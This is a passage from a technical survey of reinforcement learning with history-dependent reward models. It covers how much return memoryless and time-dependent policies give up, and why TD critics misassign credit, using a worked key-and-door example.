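This holds for every action if the state determines the memory, so that $m = f(s)$ for some function $f$ in every state the agent can reach. The reward is then $R(s,a,f(s))$, an ordinary Markovian reward that is the same for every policy. Sinha and Mahajan give a slightly weaker condition that is enough for the reward, which is that the expected reward given the full history depends only on the agent's input and action. At the junction, adding the step number to the agent's input is enough, since it determines the bit.

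If nobody knows what the memory contains, an algorithm can try to reconstruct it. Hyde and Santos search for the smallest reward machine that resolves every reward conflict in a set of trajectories. They start with two machine states, which would be enough for the junction, and add another whenever the search fails.

*Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (Kar, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the agent an internal state that it updates at each step, and trains the update rule together with the policy to maximize reward. An internal state that can store the whole history loses no information, but the practical aim is a much smaller state.

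A partial summary of the memory reduces the spread on average but can increase it in particular cases, as *JUCAL* (2026) notes about extra features in general. Suppose $p = 0.1$ and the agent has a detector that always beeps when the agent has the key and beeps one time in nine when it doesn't. The detector beeps on 20 per cent of visits, and half of those beeps are false. The variance of "door" is 0.25 after a beep and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.05, compared with 0.09 without the detector.

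Adding memory to a reward model can also make its rewards vary for the same image. The reward model in *Rewarding DINO* (2026) scores camera images and gives identical images the same reward, even when something relevant is out of view. The paper mentions a memory unit as one remedy. With that change, a policy that sees only the current image would receive different rewards for images it can't tell apart.

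The spread also vanishes if the policy reaches each state by only one kind of history. If the coffee robot enters the office only after somebody has ordered, delivering coffee there always earns a reward, even though the state doesn't include the order. Some agents learn such behaviour by themselves. When Barsainyan and colleagues hid part of the right side of the screen in a boxing game, the agents learned to keep their opponents in the visible part. But this depends on how the policy acts, so a random exploratory action or a policy update can bring the spread back.

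At the junction, only $p = 0$ avoids mixing the two histories, and that policy never earns any reward. As $p$ approaches 1, the variance of the reward for "door" approaches 0 and its mean approaches 1, but the agent makes more and more useless trips for the key before it opens the door. At $p = 1$ it never opens the door, so the averaged reward for "door" is undefined.

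## How much return a policy without memory gives up

At the junction, an agent with memory can fetch the key once and then open the door, which earns 0.9. The best policy that sees only the current state earns about 0.52. If the reward depended only on the current state and action, there would be no gap.

### Why ordinary rewards need no memory

Take any policy $\pi$, including one that uses the whole history. Let

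$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \, P_\pi(s_t = s,\, a_t = a)$$

be the expected number of times it takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later times discounted. This is the policy's occupancy measure. If the reward is an ordinary function $r(s,a)$, the expected return is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \rho_\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a),$$

so two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same return.

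Every policy has a memoryless copy with the same occupancy measure. The copy chooses each action as often as $\pi$ does in that state:

$$\tilde\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\rho_\pi(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \rho_\pi(s,a')} .$$

To see that the frequencies match, write $\rho_\pi(s)$ for the total over actions and $\mu(s')$ for the probability of starting in $s'$. An agent is in $s'$ either because it started there or because it moved there, so

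$$\rho_\pi(s') = \mu(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} \rho_\pi(s)\, \tilde\pi(a \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s,a) .$$

The copy's totals satisfy the same equations, which have only one solution when the discount is below 1, so the two sets of totals are equal. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) gives the result for continuous states as well, such as joint angles, and cites a 1988 proof by Borkar.

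The copy may have to randomise its actions, although an optimal policy for an ordinary reward never needs to (Derman, Dalal and Mannor, 2021, *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies*).

The matching argument works only if the discounted counts are finite. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022) gives a counterexample with one state and no discounting. A policy picks action A or B with equal probability at the first step and takes A at every later step, so it takes B 0.5 times on average. A memoryless policy takes B either never or infinitely often.

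### Where the argument breaks

When the reward also depends on the memory $m$, the return becomes

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a,m} \rho_\pi(s,a,m)\, R(s,a,m) .$$

The memoryless copy still takes each action in each state as often as $\pi$ does, but it may divide those visits differently between memories.

At the junction, the policy "key, then door" has an occupancy of 1 for "key" and 0.9 for "door", so its copy chooses "key" with probability $1/1.9$, or about 0.53, at every visit. The copy has the same occupancies, but its return is only 0.43 because it often chooses "door" before it has the key. Useless second and third trips to the key make up for the "key" actions it misses.

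*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) reaches the same conclusion starting from preferences. If a person may rank whole trajectories in any consistent way, the optimal policy generally depends on the entire past. Recovering the Markovian case requires an additional axiom.

### Four classes of policy

The loss in return depends on the class of policy. A deterministic memoryless policy takes one fixed action in each state, while a randomised one chooses actions with fixed probabilities in each state. Time-dependent policies form a larger class, and history-dependent policies, which receive all earlier states and actions, form the largest. Each class includes the one before it, so the best return cannot fall from one class to the next.

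Both deterministic memoryless policies earn 0 at the junction. One opens the door without the key, and the other fetches the key forever.

For a randomised policy that chooses "key" with probability $p$, let $W$ be the expected return from the junction once the agent has the key. It opens the door with probability $1-p$, and otherwise makes a useless trip and is back where it was one step later:

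$$W = (1-p) + 0.9\,p\,W, \qquad\text{so}\qquad W = \frac{1-p}{1-0.9p} .$$

At the start, the agent has to choose "key" to earn anything, so

$$J(p) = 0.9\,p\,W = \frac{0.9\,p\,(1-p)}{1-0.9p} .$$

The derivative is zero where $0.9p^2 - 2p + 1 = 0$, which gives $p \approx 0.76$ and a return of about 0.52. That is 58 per cent of what a policy with memory earns.

Randomising helps here because the agent needs to use both actions in the same state, but it has to randomise afresh at each visit. An agent that tossed a coin once, at the start of the episode, and then followed one of the two deterministic policies would still earn 0. Sinha and Mahajan point out that, by Kuhn's theorem in game theory, the two ways of randomising are equivalent for an agent that remembers everything it has seen and done, which a memoryless agent does not.

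The loss at the junction also depends on the discount. With $c = \sqrt{1-\gamma}$, the best probability is $1/(1+c)$ and the best return is $(1-c)/(1+c)$. That return is 0.17 at $\gamma = 0.5$, against 0.5 with memory, and 0.82 at $\gamma = 0.99$, against 0.99 with memory. Useless trips only delay the reward, so when $\gamma$ is close to 1 the agent can make many of them and almost always has the key when it opens the door.

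Randomising works much less well if a wrong action can't be undone. Kausik and colleagues use the example of a combination lock with a single state, where the policy enters one digit at each step. Suppose the combination has four different digits and the policy is rewarded only for opening the lock. The best randomised memoryless policy picks each of the four digits with probability 1/4 and opens the lock once in 256 attempts on average, while a time-dependent policy can enter the correct digit at each step and open it every time.

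The step number is enough at the junction too, so a time-dependent policy earns the full 0.9.

In another case, from Sinha and Mahajan, knowing the step number helps and randomising apparently doesn't. An agent walks along an endless row of cells. In each cell, one of two actions gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent right, while the other gives a reward of −1 and sends it back to the first cell. The agent sees only which of two colours the cell has, so it can't tell which action is correct. A fixed schedule of actions is correct at every step and gets a return of 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$. The best deterministic memoryless policy gets about 4.0, and in simulations randomised ones did no better.

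Randomising cannot improve the best expected return of a policy that can use the step number. If the rules for the other steps stay fixed, the expected return is linear in the action probabilities at any one step, so some deterministic choice at that step is at least as good as a random one. This reasoning fails for a memoryless policy because it uses the same probability at several steps, which produces the product $p(1-p)$ at the junction.

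### When the step number is not enough

Kausik and colleagues prove that a clock cannot always replace memory, although the junction might suggest that it can. In their example, every time-dependent policy loses at least a quarter of the achievable return.

The example has two states, $s_1$ and $s_2$, and two actions, $a_1$ and $a_2$. Every episode starts in $s_1$, and each later state is $s_1$ or $s_2$ with equal probability, whatever the agent does. The return is 1 if the agent plays $a_2$ until $s_2$ first appears and $a_1$ from then on, and 0 otherwise. A policy that remembers whether $s_2$ has appeared can always get a return of 1.

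In their printed proof, a time-dependent policy plays $a_2$ with the same probability in both states at each step. But such a policy can also see the state, so the calculation needs to be redone.

Consider the third step of an episode of three or more steps, when the agent is in $s_1$. The states so far were either $s_1, s_1, s_1$ or $s_1, s_2, s_1$, each with probability 1/4. After the first sequence the agent has to play $a_2$, and after the second it has to play $a_1$. A time-dependent policy receives the same input in both cases. If it plays $a_2$ with probability $q$, its chance of success is at most

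$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac14\, q + \tfrac14\,(1-q) = \tfrac34 ,$$

where the first term covers episodes with $s_2$ at the third step.

The bound is exact, as shown by a policy that plays $a_2$ in $s_1$ at the first two steps and $a_1$ otherwise. This policy fails only if the first three states are all $s_1$, which happens with probability 1/4, so it earns 3/4 however long the episode is. The lemma therefore still holds for three or more steps. With only two steps, the state and the step number together determine the right action, so a policy without memory gives up no return.

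This loss doesn't shrink with training. A learning algorithm that produces only time-dependent policies loses at least 2,500 units of return over 10,000 episodes, and the total grows in proportion to the number of episodes. The algorithms that Kausik and colleagues propose use the history, and their total loss grows only with the square root of the number of episodes, up to logarithmic factors.

Memoryless policies do much worse on the same example when episodes are long. The sensible deterministic policy plays $a_2$ in $s_1$ and $a_1$ in $s_2$, and it succeeds only if the agent never returns to $s_1$ after leaving it. In ten-step episodes, 10 of the 512 possible state sequences meet this condition. A policy that randomises in $s_1$, playing $a_2$ there about 26 per cent of the time, raises the return slightly, to 0.05.

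| Best policy of each class | Junction, $\gamma = 0.9$ | Two-state example, ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic memoryless | 0 | 0.02 |
| Randomised memoryless | 0.52 | 0.05 |
| Time-dependent | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| History-dependent | 0.9 | 1 |

The loss can also exceed a quarter. In an example from Han and colleagues, the agent starts in one of two states with equal probability, moves to a common state, and then has to choose the action that corresponds to its starting state. A time-dependent policy cannot use the starting state when it chooses, so it earns half of what a history-dependent policy earns. With $n$ starting states and $n$ actions, it would earn $1/n$ as much, so making a policy time-dependent does not guarantee any fixed share of the history-dependent return.

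### Finding the best memoryless policy

A policy that can't observe the reward memory faces a partially observable problem, as Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi (2025) note in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes*. Researchers have studied memoryless policies for such problems since the 1990s. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, included randomised policies in the search and defined a value for a probability distribution over hidden states instead of for a single known state.

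Memoryless policies also had a practical appeal, because methods that estimate the hidden state are notorious for needing a lot of computation, as Williams and Singh say in *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies*. *Learning Policies with External Memory* notes that memoryless policies do fairly well in many partially observable tasks, so the examples above aren't necessarily typical.

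The best memoryless policy can be hard to compute. *Learning Policies with External Memory* credits Littman with proving in 1994 that the problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P equals NP.

Littman's result covers hidden states in general, where the hidden part can also affect what happens next. The problem is still hard when only the reward depends on history. A construction from 3-SAT shows this. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true-or-false values satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause is a condition on three variables. In the construction, each state stands for a variable, and the two actions set it to true or false. An episode visits three states at random, and the reward at the end is 1 if the three variables form a clause and the chosen values satisfy it.

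A deterministic memoryless policy gives each variable one fixed value. It earns the maximum only if those values satisfy every clause in the list, so a method for finding the best such policy could also solve 3-SAT. Randomising doesn't avoid this difficulty, because the expected reward is linear in each variable's probability. At the last step, a policy with memory can use the history to identify the clause being tested and choose a value that satisfies it. Removing memory can therefore both lower the best return and make the problem harder to solve.

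Sinha and Mahajan explain the difficulty by treating the search as a decentralised control problem. The agent can't remember what it knew at earlier steps, so the agents at different steps are like teammates who share a goal but can't talk to each other. The usual method of solving each state separately therefore doesn't apply.

For time-dependent policies, they describe a method in which a designer plans the whole sequence of rules in advance. The designer observes nothing during the episode, but can calculate the probability of each combination of state and memory at every step and uses these probabilities to choose the next rule. At the junction, the bit is certain to be 0 at the first step and then 1, so the designer picks "key" and then "door". In larger problems, the method has to search an infinite set of probability distributions.

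Whether common learning algorithms find even a good memoryless policy is a separate matter.

### Rewards for which little is lost

For their delayed rewards, each of which covers a whole interval, Han and colleagues look for a condition that makes memory unnecessary. They call a reward past-invariant if the better of two continuations is the same whatever came before. For histories $g$ and $h$ of equal length and continuations $x$ and $y$ of equal length,

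$$r(g,x) > r(g,y) \quad\text{exactly when}\quad r(h,x) > r(h,y),$$

where $r(g,x)$ is the reward for an interval that begins with $g$ and ends with $x$. The example with two starting states violates this, because the right action after one start is the wrong one after the other.

Even with a past-invariant reward, a policy can need to know more than the state and the position within the interval. The authors show this with a counterexample they call bizarre, in which the best choice depends on the stakes. Suppose the starting state sets a stake of 10 or 1, which the policy no longer sees when it chooses between $+1$ and $-1$. The interval pays the stake times the choice, so $+1$ is always better within the interval, but $-1$ leads to a later reward of 5. With a stake of 1, the agent should choose $-1$ and collect $-1 + 5 = 4$ instead of 1. With a stake of 10, it should choose $+1$ and collect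 10 instead of $-10 + 5 = -5$.

The counterexample also seems to contradict the result in the body of their paper that, under past-invariance, the ranking of actions by expected return is the same for every history. The proof infers a ranking of expected totals from a ranking of single outcomes, which isn't valid in general.

A reward for the best moment of an episode causes a similar problem. Suppose the agent can choose between a certain 5 and an even chance of 0 or 9, and only its highest score in the episode counts. If it has scored nothing yet, the certain 5 is better than the gamble's average of 4.5. If it already has a 4, the gamble is better because it leaves the agent with 4 or 9, an average of 6.5. This matters if people judge episodes partly by their peaks.

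A stronger condition does remove the need for history. It requires the difference between two continuations, and not just their order, to be the same after every history:

$$r(g,x) - r(g,y) = r(h,x) - r(h,y) .$$

When the reward is a weighted sum of step rewards, some optimal policy needs no history within the interval. Han and colleagues say this is also true of most real tasks, but they don't measure it. It seems doubtful for rewards that were given a memory because order matters.

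Few learned rewards will meet such a condition exactly, so it is more useful to know how much return is lost when one nearly does. Sinha and Mahajan describe bounds on this loss for a summary of the history that approximately predicts the reward and the summary's own next value. Here the reward memory never affects the environment, so the only remaining error is in predicting the reward.

The bound is then easy to derive. Suppose some ordinary reward $\hat r(s,a)$ stays within $\varepsilon$ of $R(s,a,m)$ for every memory. Replacing $R$ by $\hat r$ changes any policy's return by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. A memoryless policy that is optimal for $\hat r$ therefore loses at most

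$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

compared with the best history-dependent policy. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the loss is at most 2 on a scale of 100. At the junction, the reward for "door" is 0 or 1, so $\varepsilon$ can't be below 0.5, and the bound of 10 is useless.

In *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback*, Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025) instead use the trajectory's total score to bound the loss. They start from a ranking of all trajectories and jointly choose both a score $u(\tau)$ for each trajectory that agrees with the ranking and an ordinary reward for each step, state and action, so that the sums of the rewards come as close as possible to the scores. If $\eta^*$ is the sum of the squared errors over all trajectories, optimising the ordinary reward loses at most $2\sqrt{\eta^*}$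 in expected score. The rewards may differ from step to step, so the resulting policy is time-dependent.

In the example with two starting states, the best ordinary reward gives each of the four trajectories a total of 0.5, while the true scores are 0 and 1. The squared errors sum to 1 and the bound is 2, which is larger than the range of the score. Using the largest single error instead of the sum gives a bound of 1, by the same argument as for $\varepsilon$. The actual loss of the best time-dependent policy is 0.5. Sums of errors get worse as episodes get longer, because the number of trajectories grows exponentially. With two states and two actions, there are already about a million ten-step trajectories, and the method needs a score for each.

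When only a ranking is available, a small $\eta^*$ also implies only that some set of scores consistent with the ranking is nearly Markovian. The judge's own scores may differ. Drago and colleagues show why that matters with three trajectories. One policy produces the best trajectory half the time and the middle one half the time, and another produces the best 80 per cent of the time and the worst 20 per cent. With scores of 4, 2 and 0, the second policy has the higher average score, 3.2 against 3. If the worst score is −2 instead, the ranking is unchanged, but the first policy has the higher average, 3 against 2.8.

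### Giving the policy some memory back

When the loss is large, the reward memory can be added to the state. A larger state takes more data to learn about, but Trapasso and colleagues show that the increase can be modest, because the environment behaves the same way whatever the memory is. With 100 states, 4 actions and 10 memory values, an algorithm that treats each combination separately has to sample 4,000 cases repeatedly. Their algorithm learns how the environment responds to each of the 400 state-action pairs once and reuses the result for every memory value. It also has to learn how the memory changes, but if that update is deterministic, one observation of each case is enough. In their experiments, the algorithm needed roughly 10 to 100 times fewer samples than the methods they compared it with.

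This assumes that the agent observes the memory and that the memory takes a small number of values. An LSTM's hidden state is a vector of real numbers, so the saving doesn't carry over directly, although the update rule is known from the reward model's code.

A policy can also learn its own summary of the history, as in Kar and colleagues' method. They prove that if an ideal way of updating the summary exists, a policy that uses it is optimal among all history-dependent policies. In the two-state example, a single bit that records whether $s_2$ has appeared would be enough. For training, they prove only that the gradient of the expected return approaches zero, which can also happen at a policy whose summary leaves out something it needs.

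## How value learning credits the wrong actions

The best memoryless policy at the junction chooses "key" about 76 per cent of the time and earns 0.52, but common learning algorithms don't find it. An agent that starts by choosing each action half the time earns 0.41. Temporal-difference (TD) learning then makes it fetch the key less and less often, until it earns almost nothing.

### One value for different memories

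Many algorithms train two programs side by side: the actor, which is the policy, and the critic, which estimates the value of each action. In TD learning, the critic $Q(s,a)$ moves after each step towards the target

$$y_t = r_t + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s_{t+1})\, Q(s_{t+1}, a') .$$

The first term is the reward the agent has just received, and the second is the critic's estimate of the rewards that come later. A Monte Carlo estimate uses the return that actually followed, which is known only once the episode ends, so it doesn't rely on other estimates.

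With an ordinary reward, both methods settle on the same values. With a history-dependent reward they can differ, because $Q(s_{t+1}, a')$ is the same number whatever the memory is when the agent reaches $s_{t+1}$. An action may change the memory and so raise a reward many steps later. If the next state looks the same whether or not the agent took that action, the second term of the target is also the same, and the action gets no credit for the later reward.

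Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*, describe exactly what TD computes in such cases. It finds the correct values for the substitute problem with averaged rewards, which they call the effective MDP. In that problem, chance redraws the hidden part of the situation at every step. Monte Carlo estimation follows the real course of events and averages only at the end. (Allen and colleagues use the gap between the two as a test for missing memory.)

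In one example, an agent in a maze sees a colour at the start, walks down a corridor, and has to turn up or down at the end depending on the colour. In the effective MDP, turning up reaches the goal half the time whatever the colour was.

### The junction under both estimates

In the junction's effective MDP, "door" gives a reward of 1 with probability $p$, whether or not the agent has just fetched the key. The key is useless there, and fetching it only delays the reward. The TD values, counting every visit equally, are therefore

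$$Q_{\text{TD}}(\text{door}) = p, \qquad Q_{\text{TD}}(\text{key}) = \gamma\left[\,p\,Q_{\text{TD}}(\text{key}) + (1-p)\,p\,\right] = \frac{\gamma p(1-p)}{1-\gamma p} .$$

The Monte Carlo value of "door" is also $p$. But the returns that follow "key" all come from an agent that really has the key, so

$$Q_{\text{MC}}(\text{key}) = \frac{\gamma(1-p)}{1-\gamma p} .$$

At $p = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the two methods disagree about which action is better:

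| Estimate | "door" | "key" |
|---|---|---|
| TD | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Monte Carlo | 0.50 | 0.82 |

The disagreement comes from the value of returning to the junction. TD always estimates it at 0.45, but an agent that has just fetched the key gets 0.91 on average.

Nor is $p = 0.5$ an unlucky choice. Subtracting one TD value from the other gives

$$Q_{\text{TD}}(\text{door}) - Q_{\text{TD}}(\text{key}) = \frac{p(1-\gamma)}{1-\gamma p},$$

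which is positive for every $p$ above 0. It is the cost of waiting for a reward that seems to be equally likely either way. An actor that shifts probability towards the action with the higher value will therefore lower $p$ from any starting point. The shift slows down as $p$ approaches 0, because the gap shrinks with $p$, but it never reverses. Meanwhile the true return would rise with $p$ all the way up to 0.76.

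Q-learning fails faster because its target uses the best next action instead of the policy's own mixture of actions. Suppose the agent explores by choosing "key" with a fixed probability $b$ between 0 and 1. The values settle at $b$ for "door" and $0.9b$ for "key", by the convergence theorem that Sinha and Mahajan present. For every such $b$, the policy that picks the action with the higher value opens the door immediately and earns 0.

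### The term that TD leaves out

The return at the junction is the product of two factors, the discounted number of times the agent chooses "door" and the average reward when it does:

$$J(p) = \frac{1-p}{1-\gamma p} \times \gamma p .$$

The average is $\gamma p$ here because it discounts later visits. Raising $p$ makes the agent choose "door" later, which lowers the first factor, but also makes it more likely to have the key, which raises the second. At $p = 0.5$, the first effect changes the return at a rate of −0.15 and the second at +0.82, so the true gradient is +0.67.

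An actor with a TD critic follows only the −0.15 because it treats the average reward for "door" as a fixed property of the door, when that average results from the actor's own behaviour.

Sinha and Mahajan say more generally that an actor with such a critic follows the gradient of a substitute objective, the policy's value in the averaged problem, instead of the gradient of the true return. This holds at the junction only if the averaged reward stays fixed while the policy changes. If the averaged reward changes with the policy, the substitute objective rises and falls with the true return, and its gradient also favours "key" up to 0.76.

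### Mixing the two estimates

Many algorithms use a compromise called TD($\lambda$), which averages over targets that look one step ahead, two steps ahead, and so on. At $\lambda = 0$ it is ordinary TD, and at $\lambda = 1$ it is Monte Carlo. Applying Allen and colleagues' general formula to the junction leaves the value of "door" at $p$ and gives

$$Q_\lambda(\text{key}) = \frac{\gamma(1-p)\left(p + \lambda(1-p)\right)}{1-\gamma p} .$$

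At $p = 0.5$ this is $0.41(1+\lambda)$, so "key" ranks higher once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.22. With $\lambda = 0.95$, a common setting, the updates settle near $p = 0.71$ and the agent earns 0.51, almost as much as the best memoryless policy.

However, the junction example makes this remedy look more effective than it usually is, because the agent can open the door one step after fetching the key. If the door were 50 steps from the key, targets that extend far enough to include the door would have only $0.95^{50}$, or about 8 per cent, of the total weight. The choice of algorithm also matters, because Deep Q-Networks and Soft Actor-Critic, which Early and colleagues used, normally use one-step targets. So does Implicit Q-Learning, the usual choice for logged data.

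### Three faults with delayed rewards

Han and colleagues study delayed rewards that arrive once per interval and identify three faults in standard critics: off-policy bias, fixed-point bias and high variance. Their analysis is useful here because it covers tasks where the best policy needs no memory, so only the critic goes wrong.

Off-policy bias is the distortion from averaging over data from older policies, and it can reverse the ranking of two actions. Suppose an interval has two steps, and the sum of both step rewards is given at the end. On the second step, the reward is 0 for "left" and 1 for "right". An early version of the policy got 10 on the first step and then chose "left" nine times in ten. A later version got 0 on the first step and then chose "left" one time in ten. With equal amounts of stored data from both versions, the average total reward is 9 after "left" and 2 after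 "right". The critic rates "left" higher, although it is the worse action, because it was more common after a good first step.

Fresh data from the current policy would remove that bias but not the fixed-point bias, which Han and colleagues demonstrate with a small example. Episodes last two steps and start in state A or state B with equal probability:

- In A, the agent chooses between $a_0$, which is worth 0.01 and leads to C, and $a_1$, which is worth 1 and leads to D.
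- In B, the only action is worth −1 and also leads to D.
- In C and D there is again only one action, worth 0, after which the agent receives the total for the episode.

The agent should obviously choose $a_1$. Let $p$ be the probability that it does. Then D pays 1 to agents that came from A and −1 to those that came from B, and its average payment is

$$Q(D) = \frac{p \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot (-1)}{p + 1} = \frac{p-1}{p+1} .$$

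This is never above 0. TD gives $a_1$ the discounted value of D, which is therefore 0 at best, and gives $a_0$ the value $0.01\gamma$. So the policy switches to $a_0$, even if it was choosing $a_1$ every time before the update. Its expected return falls from 0 to $-0.495\gamma$. (The paper prints the value of D as $(p-1)/2$, which doesn't divide by the share of episodes that reach D, but the conclusion is the same.)

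The penalty for starting in B has nothing to do with the decision in A, but it lowers the estimated value of $a_1$ because both paths pass through the same state. Monte Carlo estimation avoids this error. Every episode that begins with $a_1$ ends with a reward of 1, so $a_1$ gets a value of $\gamma$.

The third fault is high variance. If an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step, its rewards have no variance, but if it receives 20 at every twentieth step and nothing in between, the mean is still 1 and the variance across randomly drawn steps is 19. Han and colleagues cite earlier work in which a delay of five steps was already enough to reduce performance severely. This fault should matter less for reward models like the Preference Transformer, which give a reward at every step. The two biases arise whenever the critic pools histories that lead to different rewards, even without a delay,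 as the junction shows.

### A critic that receives the history

The critic is used only during training, so it can have inputs that the policy lacks. Han and colleagues give it every state and action since the interval began, while the policy still receives only the current state and its position in the interval. They prove that the correct values are then the only fixed point of TD learning for data from any mixture of policies, provided the data contains every possible history.

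In the example with states A to D, the critic now has separate values for reaching D from A and from B. It gives $a_1$ a value of $\gamma$, and a single update produces the best policy.

At the junction, the single bit of reward memory is all the history the critic needs. At $p = 0.5$, the correct values are:

| Reward memory | "door" | "key" |
|---|---|---|
| Without the key | 0 | 0.82 |
| With the key | 1 | 0.82 |

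Each row accounts for half the visits, so averaging the rows equally gives 0.50 for "door" and 0.82 for "key". These are the same values as Monte Carlo gives, and the actor therefore now raises $p$ instead of lowering it.

But even with a perfectly accurate critic, the policy's return can't exceed 0.52, because the better action is "key" in the first row and "door" in the second, and the policy has to give each action the same probability in both.

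Han and colleagues' guarantee that each update improves the policy doesn't apply to the junction, because it assumes that the ranking of actions is the same after every history. When the rankings conflict, the actor's update depends on how much weight each history gets. Their algorithm takes these weights from the stored data, which comes partly from older policies, so the update can make the policy worse even if every value in the table is correct.

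### Splitting the critic in two

A critic that takes in a long sequence is hard to train. Han and colleagues therefore split it into a part for the history and a part for the current step:

$$Q(\text{history}, s_t, a_t) = H(\text{history}) + C(s_t, a_t) .$$

Only $C$ depends on the current action, so the actor's gradient uses $C$ alone. This removes the noise from differences between histories. An extra training term keeps $H$ close to the actual reward when applied to a complete interval, so that $H$ doesn't absorb credit that belongs to the current action.

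The split can't represent every reward. At the junction, having the key raises the value of "door" by 1 and the value of "key" by 0, but a sum of two parts has to raise both by the same amount. The best fit at $p = 0.5$ raises both by 0.5 and is wrong by 0.25 in every cell of the table. However, these errors cancel in the averages that the actor uses. $C$ is 0.32 higher for "key" than for "door", the same gap as between the Monte Carlo values. The errors cancel because the data comes from the current policy, which chooses actions independently of the bit. In older stored data, the action and the bit can be correlated, in which case the errors no longer cancel.

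Han and colleagues trained standard simulated robots, such as a hopper, a walker and a four-legged ant, giving the agent the sum of its rewards every 15 to 20 steps instead of a reward at each step. They compared ordinary Soft Actor-Critic with versions whose critic received the history, using about seven runs of each. The versions with history did better. Those with the split critic learned faster and more steadily than one with a plain recurrent network, and the actor's gradient varied less. The best form of $H$ was a fairly simple sum of terms for single steps and for pairs of neighbouring steps.

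In a second comparison, with one reward every 20 steps on five tasks, the split critics performed nearly as well as an agent trained for a million steps with the ordinary step rewards. They also clearly beat three earlier methods for delayed rewards, but two of those learn only from fresh data, which generally takes more experience, so that comparison doesn't isolate the critic's effect. The comparison with ordinary Soft Actor-Critic isolates it better because the shared settings were the same, though the researchers tuned the strength of the extra training term for their own method.

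In most of these tasks, the return is a plain sum of step rewards, so a policy needs no history. The results show that a better critic finds a good memoryless policy when one exists, but they provide little evidence about tasks where every memoryless policy is poor.

Two further sets of tasks reward the best single step in the interval or a nonlinear function of the average. The split critics again did better. Han and colleagues say that both rewards are past-invariant, meaning that earlier steps never change which continuation is better. This isn't strictly true of the best-step reward, because after a high enough peak, two continuations that would otherwise earn different rewards earn the same one.

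Holmes and Chi (2025), in *Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards*, replace the reward instead of changing the critic. They train a transformer to predict an episode's return, use its attention layer to estimate what each step contributed, and store the result as a reward for that state and action. Agents trained on these rewards learned better than agents that received only the delayed return. Holmes and Chi acknowledge that only practical results justify the method. The method wouldn't help at the junction, because a reward stored for each state and action can't depend on whether the agent has the key.

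### When extra input makes the critic unbiased

An asymmetric critic, one whose inputs differ from the actor's, can help or hurt depending on what those inputs are. Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, studied actors that remember their observations and critics that receive the true state of a simulator. They proved that a critic with the state alone is generally biased, because the state doesn't include what the actor remembers and so doesn't determine what the actor will do next. A critic that receives both the state and the actor's history is unbiased.

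For a memoryless policy, this means the critic should receive both $s_t$ and $m_t$. The state determines how the policy will act, and the memory determines how the reward model will score that action. A critic given only the reward memory could not predict the policy's next action.

Baisero and Amato tested the difference on eight navigation tasks, with 20 runs per method. In one task, the agent stands at a fork between heaven and hell and must visit a priest to learn which is which. The state doesn't record the visit, much as the state at the junction doesn't record the key. A critic given only the state therefore assigned the fork the same value before and after the visit. The critic given both inputs assigned it a higher value after the visit, and only its agent learned to solve the task. The state-only critic was competitive in only one of the eight tasks.

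They also tried actors that received only the last two or four actions and observations, and these did poorly on most tasks. But the critics were limited to the same short history, so the experiment doesn't show whether the poor results came from the limits of the policy or from errors in its training.

A critic may not need the whole hidden state. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (2025) gives the critic a chosen signal instead, and finds that this can match or outperform critics with the full state. On a set of memory tasks in four connected rooms, the critic with the chosen signal beat both kinds of full-state critic. The reward memory seems a natural signal for a learned reward because it contains exactly what the state is missing, but the four-room experiment used other signals.

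### How much the extra input is worth

Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025), in *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*, put bounds on the errors of both kinds of critic after a finite amount of training. They assume that the critic is a weighted sum of fixed features. For a critic that receives only the actor's input, the bound has four terms:

1. A learning error that shrinks with the number of updates $K$, in proportion to $K^{-1/4}$.
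2. An error from features that can't represent the true values.
3. An error from the difference between the states where the critic trains and those its targets refer to.
4. An aliasing error, which grows with the distance between what the full history implies about the hidden state and what the actor's input implies.

The aliasing error doesn't shrink with more updates, but it disappears when the critic also receives the hidden state, which here means giving it $(s_t, m_t)$ instead of $s_t$.

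Lambrechts and colleagues then extend the result to the actor. They bound how far its return falls short of that of the best policy with the same input, and this bound also has no aliasing term. For the junction, the theorem therefore bounds the distance to 0.52 but not the distance to 0.9.

The extra input also weakens their bound, because the actor has to fit the critic's preferences and a memoryless actor can't fit preferences that depend on the memory. At the junction with $p = 0.5$, the critic values "key" 0.82 above "door" before the agent has the key and 0.18 below it afterwards. The actor can only fit an average of the two, which leaves a typical error of about 0.25. The average is still the right direction for the update, so this error doesn't make the policy worse.

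*Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024) proves a more serious limit on speed. Under assumptions about computational hardness, the basic asymmetric method can need more samples than any polynomial in the size of the problem. That result concerns actors that use the whole history, so it doesn't directly cover memoryless ones. But even at the junction, correct values require the right data, which a policy with $p = 0$ never produces.

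### Policy gradients from whole returns

An actor can also do without a critic. In the oldest policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, the agent plays an episode and makes each action more likely in proportion to the return that followed it. Kar and colleagues prove that this remains correct when rewards and observations depend on the entire history. With $\theta$ for the policy's parameters and $G_t$ for the discounted return from step $t$ onwards, their theorem for a memoryless policy becomes

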